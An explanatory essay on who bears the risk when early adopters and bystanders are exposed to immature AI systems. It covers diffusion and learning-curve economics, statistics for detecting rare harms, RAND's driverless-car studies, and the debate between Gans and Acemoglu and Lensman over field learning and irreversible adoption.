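# Who Bears the Risk When Early Adopters Test Immature AI Systems in the Field

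## How adoption, learning and spillovers work

An early adopter is a person or firm that uses a new product while its faults are still largely unknown. Makers of artificial intelligence (AI) depend heavily on such customers. They release driverless cars before anyone knows how often or in what ways the cars fail. They do the same with AI agents, which take actions such as sending email, running code or buying things rather than only answering questions. Real use then exposes the faults, a process called field learning or, among economists, learning by doing. The maker can then build a safer system, and later customers can make better-informed choices. But some of the harm along the way falls on bystanders, people who can be hurt by a system they never chose to use, such as a pedestrian in front of a driverless car. Whether society gets too much or too little of this testing is partly an economic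 question and partly a statistical one, and most of the relevant ideas come from technologies much older than AI.

### Who adopts first

The best-known case is hybrid corn, which American farmers began to plant around 1930. Breeders made the seed by crossing inbred lines, and it yielded some 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, the communication scholar Everett Rogers (2003) describes a study of 259 Iowa farmers by the sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross. By 1933, five years after the first farmers tried the seed, 10 percent had adopted it. By 1936, 40 percent had, and by 1941 all but two had. Plotted over time, the total number of adopters forms an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off.

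The economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted curves of this kind, called logistic curves, to each state and crop district. The share of corn land under hybrid seed at time t is

share(t) = K / (1 + e^(−s(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, s the steepness and m the moment when the share reaches half its ceiling. Growth at any moment is proportional to the share already converted, multiplied by the fraction of the ceiling still to go. It is therefore slow when there are few adopters to imitate, and slow again when there are few people left to convert.

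In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) later attributed the differences between regions mostly to profit. Seed companies entered the richest markets first, and farmers switched faster where the gain per acre and per farm was larger. One reason he gave was that a cautious farmer needs fewer trials to notice that a new method is better when the improvement is large. By the same logic, rare harms are harder to discover. A large benefit shows up in one harvest, while a fault that affects one user in ten thousand may go unnoticed until adoption is rising quickly.

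Rogers's encyclopedia entry *Diffusion and Adoption of Innovations* groups adopters by when they adopt. The first 2.5 percent are "innovators" and the next 13.5 percent are "early adopters", followed by an early majority and a late majority of 34 percent each and a final 16 percent of "laggards". In ordinary use, "early adopters" covers both of the first two groups, since both buy before the faults are known. Rogers notes that innovators need money to absorb losses from unprofitable innovations. *A model for 'reverse innovation' in health care*, which applies his scheme to medicine, adds that failed innovations are most common in this group.

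The first Iowa farmers to try hybrid seed had larger farms, higher incomes and more schooling than those who came later. The average farmer began cautiously, with a trial plot of about one acre, and took three or four years to move all of his corn to the new seed. If the seed had been bad, a fairly prosperous farmer would have lost an acre of corn he had chosen to plant. A driverless car can't be tried out in such a contained way, because its trial takes place among other people.

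### The learning curve

Experience also changes the product. The economist John Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, describes how Kenneth Arrow came to build a theory on this fact. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright had reported that the labour needed to build the Nth airframe fell in proportion to N^(−1/3), so each doubling of output cut the labour per aircraft by roughly 20 percent. A learning curve is a relation of this type, in which a cost or failure rate falls as total experience grows.

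Before Arrow's *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962, reprinted 1971), economists mostly treated technical progress as a trend over time. Arrow called trend projections "basically a confession of ignorance" and complained that they give policymakers nothing to act on. He wanted economic models to include learning as a result of what firms do. If progress comes from use, a government can speed it up by encouraging use, but early use does little to speed it up if progress comes from time and research, a route known as learning by waiting.

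The curve can also be applied to failures. If n people each use a system once, and every doubling of n cuts the average failure rate by 20 percent, the rate is proportional to n^(−0.32). With ten times as many users, the rate falls to 10^(−0.32), or about 48 percent of its starting value, but the total number of failures rises to about 4.8 times what it was.

Suppose each person uses a system once, and it fails 10 times among the first 10,000 users, or once per 1,000 uses. By the time 100,000 people have used it, there have been 48 failures, an average of about 1 in 2,100. At a million users, the total is 227 and the average is about 1 in 4,400. The risk to each new user falls, but the number of people harmed keeps rising. Early users also bear more than their share of the risk, since the first 10,000 face more than twice the failure rate of the next 90,000.

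However steep the learning curve, the total number of failures cannot fall as use grows, because the count is cumulative. Even if each doubling of cumulative use halved the average failure rate, the total would stay the same. A maker who argues that wide use will reduce harm overall therefore needs a reason besides the learning curve. The system might replace a worse alternative, such as a drunk driver, or the maker might arrange for the early failures to happen where they do little damage.

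The learning curve for aircraft may not carry over to AI. Wright measured hours of labour, and a factory can get quicker at riveting without finding faults in the aircraft's design. Failure rates may also fall during a rollout because of research done elsewhere, so it can be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from use. Arrow concluded from the psychology of learning that people learn by solving new problems, and much less by repeating old ones. If that holds for AI, a maker will learn very little from the millionth routine request but may learn a great deal from a small number of unusual ones.

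### Two spillovers that pull in opposite directions

An early adopter's decision affects other people in two ways, and an adopter who looks only to private gain will ignore both.

One effect of early adoption is that other people learn from it. In *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others* (1995), Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig followed Indian farm households as they adopted the high-yielding seeds of the Green Revolution. Not knowing how to manage the new seeds was a significant barrier to adoption, and it shrank as experience grew. A farmer's profits from the seeds rose with the neighbours' experience as well as the farmer's own. But farmers did not fully account for the benefit to the village when deciding how much to plant, and each had some reason to wait for the neighbours to go first.

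Timothy Conley and Christopher Udry (2008) found similar learning in Ghana, where they mapped who talked to whom about farming. Farmers adjusted their inputs towards those of contacts who had done surprisingly well. (This kind of learning is good at spreading success. It seems less suited to spreading news of a rare disaster, which most people's contacts will never have met.)

*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) models this problem by extending the two-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses between an option with a known payoff and one whose payoff is uncertain. In their version, many players face the same choice and see each other's results. Information becomes a public good because everyone can learn from one player's experiment, so each player is tempted to wait for others to try the uncertain option.

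The encouragement effect works against free-riding. A player who experiments today may persuade others to experiment tomorrow, so everyone learns sooner. The strength of this effect depends on the details of the model. In one well-known variant, where a single success proves the risky option good, the standard symmetric equilibrium produces no more testing in total with many players than with one. In Shangen Li's more optimistic model (*Strategic Exploration for Innovation*, 2021), shared knowledge makes later innovations better, and the prospect of those innovations motivates more exploration now. This feedback loop can offset much of the free-riding.

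Players in these models bear their own losses, however, as the Indian and Ghanaian farmers mostly did. An AI system can also impose an external cost, meaning harm to third parties that neither the maker nor the user has to pay for. This leads to too much testing rather than too little, since an adopter who does not pay for part of the damage will test too readily.

Two invented examples show how firms can test too little or too much. In the first, ten firms are considering an AI agent for their bookkeeping. A trial would cost the first firm 100 in lost work, and the lessons would be worth 30 to each of the ten. Together they would gain 300 for an outlay of 100, but each firm waits because its own benefit of 30 is less than the cost of the trial. In the second, the agent is worth 150 to the firm that tries it, and the trial still costs 100. The other firms learn lessons worth 20 in total,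 but the agent misdirects payments and costs the firm's customers 200. The firm goes ahead because it gains 50, although the firms and customers together lose 130.

More generally, adopters test too little when the knowledge others gain is worth more than the harm done to them, and too much when it is worth less. Early uses usually teach the most, so as experience accumulates, others learn less from each further use. Once a system is well understood, they gain little in return for the risk they bear.

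What a farmer learns about corn spreads by conversation, whereas the maker of an AI system can collect data on failures from all its users and send everyone one correction. Because the maker profits from those lessons, it has a reason to pay for them, for instance by offering early access at a discount. Such deals can make up for adopters testing too little, but they do not help bystanders, who are not party to them.

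### Why rare harms need so many uses to show

Neither spillover is easy to measure while a system is new. Suppose a harm strikes with probability r in each use. The chance that n uses pass without a single case is (1 − r)^n. To rule out a rate of r or higher at the usual 95 percent confidence level, that chance must be no more than 5 percent:

(1 − r)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r

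The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small r, ln(1 − r) is about −r. Ruling out a harm that occurs once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 uses with no failures.

The same arithmetic shows how little a short, clean trial proves. Let p be the probability, before any evidence, that a system is harmful. Assume that a harmful system fails at rate r and a safe one never fails. After n uses without a failure, the probability that the system is harmful has dropped to

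p(1 − r)^n / [p(1 − r)^n + 1 − p]

If p is 20 percent and r is 1 in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 clean uses lowers the probability only to about 16 percent, while 30,000 clean uses lower it to close to 1 percent.

The numbers are far larger for driverless cars because road deaths are rare per mile. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock for the research organisation RAND, uses the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, more than any company was known to have at the time, about 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

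That is the easy version of the test, since it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the mileage for harder questions and for commoner harms:

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a rate no worse than that of human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the true rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
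| a rate 20% better than that of human drivers (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Power of 80 percent means the test would detect a real improvement of that size four times out of five. The table shows why researchers can draw firm conclusions about injuries from crash records long before they can about deaths. Even the injury figures need care, because about 25 percent of injuries and 60 percent of crashes go unreported, according to an estimate that Kalra and Paddock cite.

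According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), it may be impossible to gauge driverless cars' safety until a great many are on the road. Allowing them on the road early might help them match human drivers sooner and save more lives overall, but public anger at an early crash could stop the industry.

The calculation also assumes that the system and its use don't change. Lorenzo Strigini pointed this out while defending Kalra and Paddock's conclusion, in an exchange on a system-safety mailing list that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Field learning violates this assumption, since the point of finding a fault is to change the system. Miles that a car drove before a major software update are evidence about a somewhat different car. It is therefore hard for a maker to improve quickly and also accumulate a long record on one version.

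Large numbers of uses can also accumulate quickly. An AI agent with a million users may pass 30,000 uses within hours. If all million use it once before anyone reacts, a harm that occurs once in 10,000 uses will occur about a hundred times. The number of uses needed to find a fault depends on how often it occurs, but the number of people it affects after that depends on how fast the maker expands and how soon somebody reports the damage.

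### Who can end up with the loss

Four parties can bear the losses from a failure. The maker may have to refund customers, recall the product or pay damages. The adopter may lose money, data or, in a car, their life. A bystander may suffer the same harms without having benefited from the system. An adopting firm's customers are also bystanders if they did not choose the system, and they may not know it exists. An insurer or the government may cover the losses, which spreads them over people who pay premiums or taxes.

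The party that suffers a harm may not be the one that finally pays for it. If a driverless car injures a cyclist and the maker compensates her in full, the cost is no longer external, and the maker has a reason to count it before the next release. If a public hospital treats her and nobody else pays, taxpayers have in effect subsidised the test. Kalra and Paddock suggested pilot schemes in which developers, insurers, the government and consumers share liability. Bystanders are reasonably left off that list, but this does not protect them. Adopters can negotiate price, warranties and refunds with the maker in advance, whereas a pedestrian has no contract with anyone involved and bears the loss unless an insurer, a public fund or liability law shifts it.

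## The case for releasing early and learning from use

Some harms appear only when people use a system in earnest, so private testing will not find them. Wider use reveals them sooner, so that someone can act on them. People who favour early release for this reason accept that some of the harm will fall on bystanders, but they point out that delay harms people too.

The economist Joshua Gans (2024) modelled this position formally in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He was responding to a 2023 open letter in which computer scientists and AI innovators asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Gans agrees that testing before release works for products that behave the same way in the laboratory as outside it, such as drugs. It works less well when the effects depend on how people respond.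 Generative AI may demotivate students by making schoolwork harder to assess, but in the longer run it may also give them new ways to learn. A short trial could pick up the early damage, miss the later benefit and lead a regulator to hold back a harmless product. Conversely, a new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and change people's behaviour only after its release. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language summary of the paper, adds misinformation and the replacement of workers to the harms that are hard to assess without real use.

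### Gans's model, step by step

Gans models a social planner who adds up everyone's gains and losses and chooses what share of society adopts AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b per period. If the AI is harmful, full adoption also does damage d per period, and d is larger than b, so a planner who knew of the harm would not use the AI at all. Partial adoption reduces both the benefit and the damage proportionally. The planner initially believes that the AI is harmful with probability p, and multiplies second-period gains by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1.

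A share x of society adopts the AI in the first period. If the AI is harmful, the planner receives a warning with probability x before the second period begins. A safe AI never triggers a warning. Adoption is reversible in this version of the model, so the planner withdraws the AI completely after a warning.

A period without a warning is good news, though not always conclusive. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the AI is harmful falls from p to

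p(1 − x) / [p(1 − x) + 1 − p]

This is the earlier formula for a clean trial, with 1 − x in place of (1 − r)^n. Only a harmful AI can set off a warning, so a quiet period is more likely if the AI is safe. If p is 0.35, a quiet period lowers it to 0.21 when half of society adopts and to zero when everyone does.

Without any learning, each period is a separate bet with an expected payoff of b − pd, and adoption makes sense only if p is at most b/d. Suppose instead that the planner has everyone adopt in the first period and learns the truth. With probability 1 − p the AI is safe, and the planner keeps it and earns b again. With probability p it is harmful, and the planner drops it and earns nothing more. The total expected payoff is

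b − pd + δ(1 − p)b

This is zero or more when b(1 + δ) ≥ p(d + δb), which gives the rule for reversible adoption:

adopt if p ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the threshold is 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39, compared with 0.25 without learning. Learning raises the threshold whenever d is larger than b. The 2024 draft mistakenly gives the denominator as d − δb, which would put the threshold at 0.61. At p = 0.6, just below that figure, the draft's own payoff formula gives 1 − 2.4 + 0.36 = −1.04, a loss. The error does not affect the direction of the result. In the version published in *Economic Policy*, Gans (2025) also concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible.

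For example, if a planner puts p at 0.35, full adoption offers a 65 percent chance of gaining 1.9 over the two periods and a 35 percent chance of losing 3 in the first period, after which the planner stops. The expected gain is about 0.19. The planner accepts an expected loss of 0.4 in the first period to find out which of the two outcomes holds.

A more cautious trial does worse, as the same numbers show:

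| Share of society adopting in the first period | p after a period without a warning | Expected payoff over both periods |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.35 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.33 | −0.04 |
| 50% | 0.21 | −0.09 |
| 75% | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Everyone | 0 | 0.19 |

If fewer than about 38 percent adopt, even a quiet period leaves p above 0.25, so the planner gives up the AI whatever happens and the adopters have taken a risk that could not affect the decision. Above 38 percent, each extra adopter improves the planner's information enough to justify the added risk, but the trial as a whole has a net benefit only when about two-thirds of society has adopted. The planner's best choice is therefore to have either everyone adopt or nobody.

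The value of learning in the model is δp(d − b) for each unit of adoption, which is the chance that the AI is harmful multiplied by the net damage that an early warning prevents. Gans concludes that anything that makes the harm less severe, such as better tools against misinformation, also makes early discovery less valuable. A government that invests heavily in limiting the damage therefore has less reason to speed up adoption to learn.

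### Iterative deployment

AI companies have reached a similar position without a mathematical argument. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its approach iterative deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it explains that it once expected artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to arrive as a sudden jump, and so treated early systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to need. For example, it at first withheld its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and argues that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and release also gives society time to adapt.

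Critics of OpenAI's statement sometimes leave out its limits. OpenAI tests its models before and after release, and describes lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones. It also expects that some future models may be too dangerous for general release, and it might restrict those to controlled settings or trusted users.

When a Bloomberg interviewer asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how his view of the dangers of AI had changed, he said that some long-term risks were hard to imagine precisely, and that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the answer in *OpenAI #10*, guesses that releasing in steps has so far been better for safety than not doing so. But he thinks that it also speeds up the race between companies and lets people get used to changes that ought to worry them. He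 also doubts that anyone can make superintelligent systems safe mainly by reacting to faults in present ones.

Mowshowitz's doubt also applies to Gans's model, where the AI is the same in both periods, so a first period without harm is fully informative about the second. In the industry, the second period usually brings a new system with new abilities, and the old system's clean record lowers p for the new one only to the extent that they share the same faults. People learn most from early release if systems change gradually, so the disagreement is largely about how gradual progress will be.

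Another dispute is over the burden of proof. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its safety history in the post. He argued that the post subtly tilted the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Gans's rule would block a release on much weaker evidence. With the numbers above, the planner refuses to release once p passes 0.39, when the AI is still more likely to be safe than harmful.

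### The cost of waiting for near-perfect cars

The best-known numerical case for early release concerns driverless cars. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares projected US road deaths under different release rules. One rule allows sales once the cars are 10 percent safer than the average human driver, while the stricter rules delay sales until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. In the long term, the stricter rules do not save more lives under any of the conditions Kalra and Groves explored. At best the death tolls are comparable, and at worst waiting leads to more than half a million additional deaths.

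RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures in detail. In one, cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. Buyers are wary, so the cars take 40 years to account for 80 percent of miles driven, but by 2035 they are about 90 percent safer than human drivers. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on near-perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. Buyers trust them more, so they reach 80 percent of miles in 30 years. They save 580,000 lives by 2070, 520,000 fewer than in the first.

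From 2040 onwards the cars are about equally safe in both futures, so much of the gap seems to come from the head start in replacing human drivers, which takes a country decades. Learning matters earlier, when it takes the cars from 10 percent safer to 90 percent safer within 15 years of going on sale. RAND justifies this improvement by arguing that driving software learns mainly from new roads, weather and situations, which the small test fleets of 2017 encountered only slowly.

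In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) explain that their model does not predict how fast automated cars will improve or spread, so it cannot test whether the cars improve through use. The user supplies those rates, along with the growth in travel and the future safety of ordinary cars, and the model calculates the resulting deaths. *The Enemy of Good* found that waiting could match early release only if cars improved quickly without wide use, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible. If a maker could achieve that with a small fleet and computer simulation, much of the extra death toll from waiting would disappear. Crash records are needed to determine whether cars improve through use.

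Kalra told RAND that, because of the risk of a public backlash, the right time to start selling driverless cars was "probably somewhere in between" when they beat the average driver and when they are nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

The 10 percent rule would also be hard to apply. A fleet would need to drive about 50 billion miles to demonstrate a 10 percent improvement in the death rate, by Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic. No maker could drive that far before going on sale, so a regulator would have to rely on injuries, minor crashes or the maker's word. RAND's researchers conceded that nobody had an accepted way to tell when a car had passed such a threshold.

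### What a private firm lacks

The planner in Gans's model learns most by exposing everyone to the AI, can withdraw it at once, and counts all the harm it does. In practice, private firms make most release decisions, and Gans acknowledges that he does not model them.

A firm does not count all the harm unless it has to pay for it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), whose argument for gradual adoption Gans was answering, also find in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that the market adopts inefficiently when firms do not bear all the damage. Suppose a firm captures the whole benefit of 1 but pays for only half of the damage of 4. It will act as if d were 2, and the same formula gives it a threshold of about 0.66 instead of 0.39. The firm will then release systems between those two figures that the planner would hold back.

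A firm that pays for only a fifth of the damage acts as if d were 0.8, which is less than b, so it will keep selling after a clear warning. Learning from use then has no value for safety, because the firm has no financial reason to act on what it learns. Firms may also not look very hard for harms. Gans cites Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, who found that private incentives to learn about AI's harms are generally weaker than society's.

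Firms have only partial power to withdraw a system at once. A company that runs a model on its own computers can technically switch it off in minutes, but its customers may object. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, it removed earlier models. According to Platformer, the backlash was so strong that the company restored access to them within about a week and began to acknowledge publicly that some users had formed strong emotional attachments to their models. OpenAI was replacing a product rather than recalling a dangerous one, and it would have had a stronger case for holding firm if the danger had been known. Still, the episode suggests that adoption can become hard to reverse within months. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot take back the copies at all. Gans finds that even an optimistic planner should slow down when adoption is irreversible.

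For many kinds of harm, it is doubtful that society learns most by exposing everyone, whoever is in charge. Gans assumes that the chance of a warning equals the share of society that adopts. That assumption suits harms that depend on how widely people use a system, such as damage to schooling, but not faults that strike users one at a time. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses will usually appear within 30,000 uses. In a country of 300 million, 0.01 percent of the population could reach that total by using the system once each, but Gans's model would give them only a 0.01 percent chance of producing a warning.

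This changes the best policy. If p stays at 0.35 and a trial on 1 percent of society always exposes a harmful AI, the expected payoff rises to about 0.58, three times what full adoption yields, because the planner learns just as much and very few people bear the damage. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a newspaper-style column, Gans (2024) similarly recommends small-scale experiments that find harms while it is still possible to limit them. A firm running such a trial would see its own users' complaints, but it might never hear from bystanders who don't know which system hurt them.

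Even a national government does not quite match the planner in Gans's model, because it can wait for other countries to adopt first and learn from their mistakes. Like the Indian farmers who watched their neighbours, each government therefore has a reason to test too little.

### Present deaths and future savings

The engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen reject the idea that saving lives later can justify early deaths. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes this as a transfer of risk from future road users to present ones and calls a decision to deploy on that basis ethically controversial. The future benefits are also uncertain, so a planner should discount them both for time and for the chance that they never come. Koopman and Widen point to a death during road testing in 2018, which happened much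 sooner than expected from the human fatality rate.

Their objection applies more strongly to Gans's model than to RAND's simulation. In Gans's model, a planner with p between 0.25 and 0.39 knowingly accepts an expected loss in the first period for the sake of the second. In RAND's scenarios, the cars are already 10 percent safer than human drivers when they go on sale, so the average road user gains from the start.

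But that average can mislead. Koopman and Widen imagine driverless cars that have 10 percent fewer deaths than the ordinary fleet only because all of them have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The computer driver might still be worse than a person driving the same car. Early adopters would then be safer than before, but less safe than if they had driven the new car themselves.

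They also see a danger in giving every car in a fleet the same software, since a defective update can cause a cluster of severe crashes before the maker withdraws it. Calculations that predict deaths from past mileage usually treat failures as independent, as human drivers' mistakes mostly are.

Supporters of early release reply that waiting also kills people. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and many of them had no more say in the risk than a pedestrian hit by a driverless car. If driverless cars are safer, a regulator who keeps them off the road is also choosing who bears the risk.

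Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles*, accepts much of this. He writes that cars need not be perfect, and that once they are no worse than human drivers on average, they should not be delayed just to improve that average further. But he sets other conditions, including that the cars must not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group. He imagines a country where driverless cars cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children hit on school crossings by speeding cars that ran a red light. He doesn't expect this to happen, but he doubts the public would accept it, even to save 30,000 lives a year.

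Kalra and Koopman therefore disagree less than one might think from the slogans about perfection. Both would allow imperfect cars on the road, and both expect the public to judge the cars by more than the total number of deaths. The reply to Koopman and Widen fails if a maker releases a car that is still more dangerous than a human driver. Such a car would cause extra deaths early on that only later improvement could offset. RAND's figures do not show that improvement would offset them, because none of the release rules RAND compared allowed such a car to be sold.

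## The case for waiting when adoption cannot be undone

The planner in Gans's model can withdraw a harmful AI as soon as a warning arrives. The MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman modeled what to do when withdrawal may fail (working paper 2023, published 2024). In their example, once large language models are part of secondary education, schools may be unable to give them up, even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. Irreversible adoption gives society a reason to wait, provided that it learns something in the meantime.

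### Sectors, disasters and lock-in

In the model, each of the economy's many sectors uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. With probability p the new technology has seriously harmful uses, which are revealed by a "disaster". If a disaster is coming, it arrives at random at a yearly rate λ, so a rate of 0.1 means an average wait of ten years. Every sector using the new technology then has reason to return to the old one. With probability η a sector cannot switch back, and the damage is permanent. Otherwise it switches at once and suffers no damage.

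Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows in proportion to the technology's quality, because a system that writes better also writes better disinformation. They focus on sectors where the damage exceeds the output.

Each quiet year lowers p, according to the rule

dp/dt = −λp(1 − p)

The odds of a disaster shrink by a constant proportion each quiet year. If p starts at 20 percent and λ is 0.05, p falls to about 8 percent after 20 quiet years and 3 percent after 40. This resembles the clean trials described earlier, except that nobody has to use the system. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this for simplicity, but defend it on the grounds that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widespread.

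A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain this year exceeds the loss it risks. That loss is the chance that a disaster arrives this year and locks the sector in, multiplied by everything a locked-in sector loses from then on:

α·new − old > pλη × [old / (ρ − g_old) + (h − α)·new / (ρ − g_new)]

Here "new" and "old" are the qualities of the two technologies, g_new and g_old are their growth rates, α is the suitability of the new technology for the sector, h is the damage factor, and ρ is the discount rate.

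Suppose α is 1, the old technology's quality is 1, the new technology's quality is 1.1 and the damage factor is 2. The discount rate is 5 percent, the old technology grows at 2 percent a year and the new one at 3 percent, λ is 0.1, and η is 50 percent. Switching gains the sector 0.1 a year. A locked-in sector gives up the old output, which is worth 1/(0.05 − 0.02), or 33.3, today. It also produces 1.1 a year while doing damage of 2.2, a net loss worth 1.1/(0.05 − 0.03), or 55. The total loss is 88.3, and the chance of incurring it this year is p × 0.1 × 0.5, so the sector should switch only if p is below about 2.3 percent.

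Nearly all of this caution comes from the risk of lock-in. If η were 10 percent, the limit on p would rise to about 11 percent. If every sector could always switch back, the right-hand side would be zero and each one should switch immediately, however likely the disaster.

### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

If the new technology grows at 4 percent instead of 3, the net loss of a locked-in sector doubles from 55 to 110, and the limit on p drops to about 1.4 percent. A more promising technology thus has to pass a stricter test, which Acemoglu and Lensman call paradoxical. One reason is that the damage grows along with the technology. The other is that when growth is close to the discount rate, distant output counts for almost as much as present output, so a short delay does little harm compared with a permanent loss. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level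 of adoption falls to zero.

Faster growth also encourages earlier adoption, since the new technology pulls further ahead of the old one each year. If p starts at 20 percent, the sector above should switch after about 14 years if the new technology grows at 3 percent and after about 15 if it grows at 4 percent. The paradox therefore delays adoption in this sector by about six months.

It matters much more in the paper's own quantitative example, where damages range from one to five times a sector's output. The two technologies start out equally good, and the old one grows at 2 percent a year. Acemoglu and Lensman compare growth of 2.6 and 3.8 percent for the new one, based on a forecast of what AI and other automation might add to American growth. They set the discount rate at 4 percent, η at 50 percent and the average wait for a disaster at 20 years. They start p at 20 percent, twice the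 median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. Full adoption then takes about 40 years with the slower technology and almost 60 with the faster one. Their adoption condition gives these dates along the way:

| Share of sectors using the new technology | Growth of 2.6% a year | Growth of 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sector switches | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half have switched | Year 35 | Year 48 |
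| All have switched | Year 43 | Year 59 |

Adoption of the faster technology starts nine years earlier, in the least dangerous sectors, and then takes much longer to reach the dangerous ones. Adoption speeds up over time in both columns. With the slower technology, the first half of the sectors take 17 years to switch and the second half take eight.

Adoption accelerates because the expected damage is proportional to p. Once p is small, halving it roughly doubles the net damage that society can risk in the next sector. In this example p halves about every 14 years, so the acceptable damage rises faster and faster. This happens when sectors differ in how much damage the technology could do there. If they differ only in how well the technology suits them, learning tends to make adoption slow down over time.

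The paradox is fragile in other ways too. It disappears in sectors where the new technology's output would still exceed the damage after a disaster, and there faster growth justifies faster adoption. The same is true if the damage is a fixed amount that output can outgrow. (Acemoglu and Lensman add that even a small chance of large damage is a reason to wait longer.)

The paradox also depends on permanent lock-in. If the sector in the worked example could escape after ten years, the limit on p would be 10.7 percent with 3 percent growth and 10.5 percent with 4 percent growth. Ten years of lock-in would still be a good reason for caution, but the technology's growth rate would hardly affect how much caution is warranted.

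### Why firms move too soon

A private firm in the model keeps all of its sector's output but pays for only part of the damage. If the firm in the worked example paid for half, its output of 1.1 would cover its bill of 1.1 after it was locked in, and it would lose only the old output, worth 33.3. The firm would therefore switch once p fell below 6 percent, while society would want it to wait until p fell to 2.3 percent. If p started at 20 percent, the firm would switch after about seven years instead of 14.

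In the longer example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a firm pays for the square root of the damage factor, so a sector that does damage of four times its output pays for damage of only twice its output. All sectors then switch by about year 31 instead of year 43 with the slower technology, and by year 40 instead of year 59 with the faster one. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which would then be among the first to adopt.

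*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar problem among firms that fully account for their own ruin. In its model, two companies race to deploy artificial general intelligence, and a catastrophe would ruin both. The first to deploy weighs only its own loss, which is half of the total, so it still deploys too early.

Acemoglu and Lensman's preferred remedy is a tax on using the new technology, set separately for each sector at the expected value of the damage its firms do not pay for. In the worked example, with p at 2.3 percent, the tax is about 0.06 a year, or roughly 6 percent of output. Together with the firm's own expected loss of 0.04, it cancels the gain of 0.1, so the firm switches exactly when switching is best for society. The tax is higher where lock-in is more likely. It eventually falls to zero only if λ is larger than the technology's growth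 rate, because otherwise the potential damage grows faster than the perceived chance of a disaster falls.

A regulator might not know enough to set a different tax for every sector, and a uniform tax delays adoption everywhere without changing the order in which sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman instead propose keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and letting the others decide for themselves. They call this a regulatory sandbox, though the term more often means a supervised trial with a limited number of customers. Some ban of this kind is better than no regulation whenever firms pay for less than the full damage they cause.

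Either remedy requires a regulator to have some idea of the damage in each sector. *Dark Speculation* (2025) objects that the model leaves out both estimating the damage and learning about it. It adds that a regulator might greatly overestimate the probability or severity of a catastrophe. Acemoglu and Lensman think it reasonable to assume some knowledge, since the EU's proposed AI Act already sorted uses by risk. But they admit that the values in their example are hugely uncertain.

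### Gans's reply

Gans does not dispute that lock-in is a reason for caution, but he objects to how Acemoglu and Lensman model society's learning. In their model, p falls with time even if no sector has adopted the technology. If p instead stayed at 20 percent for as long as no sector adopted it, their condition in the worked example would keep the sector waiting for about 89 years with 3 percent growth, and forever with 4 percent growth.

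Gans calls their kind of learning "lab learning", because it is as if researchers could evaluate AI without releasing it. A laboratory has a fixed chance of finding the harm in each period, however many people use the system. In field learning, the chance of a warning rises with use. He then compares how many people should adopt in the first period with how many should if the planner could not learn at all:

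| | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **Field learning** | More | Fewer if the planner is optimistic, more if pessimistic |
| **Lab learning** | The same | Fewer if the planner is optimistic, the same if pessimistic |

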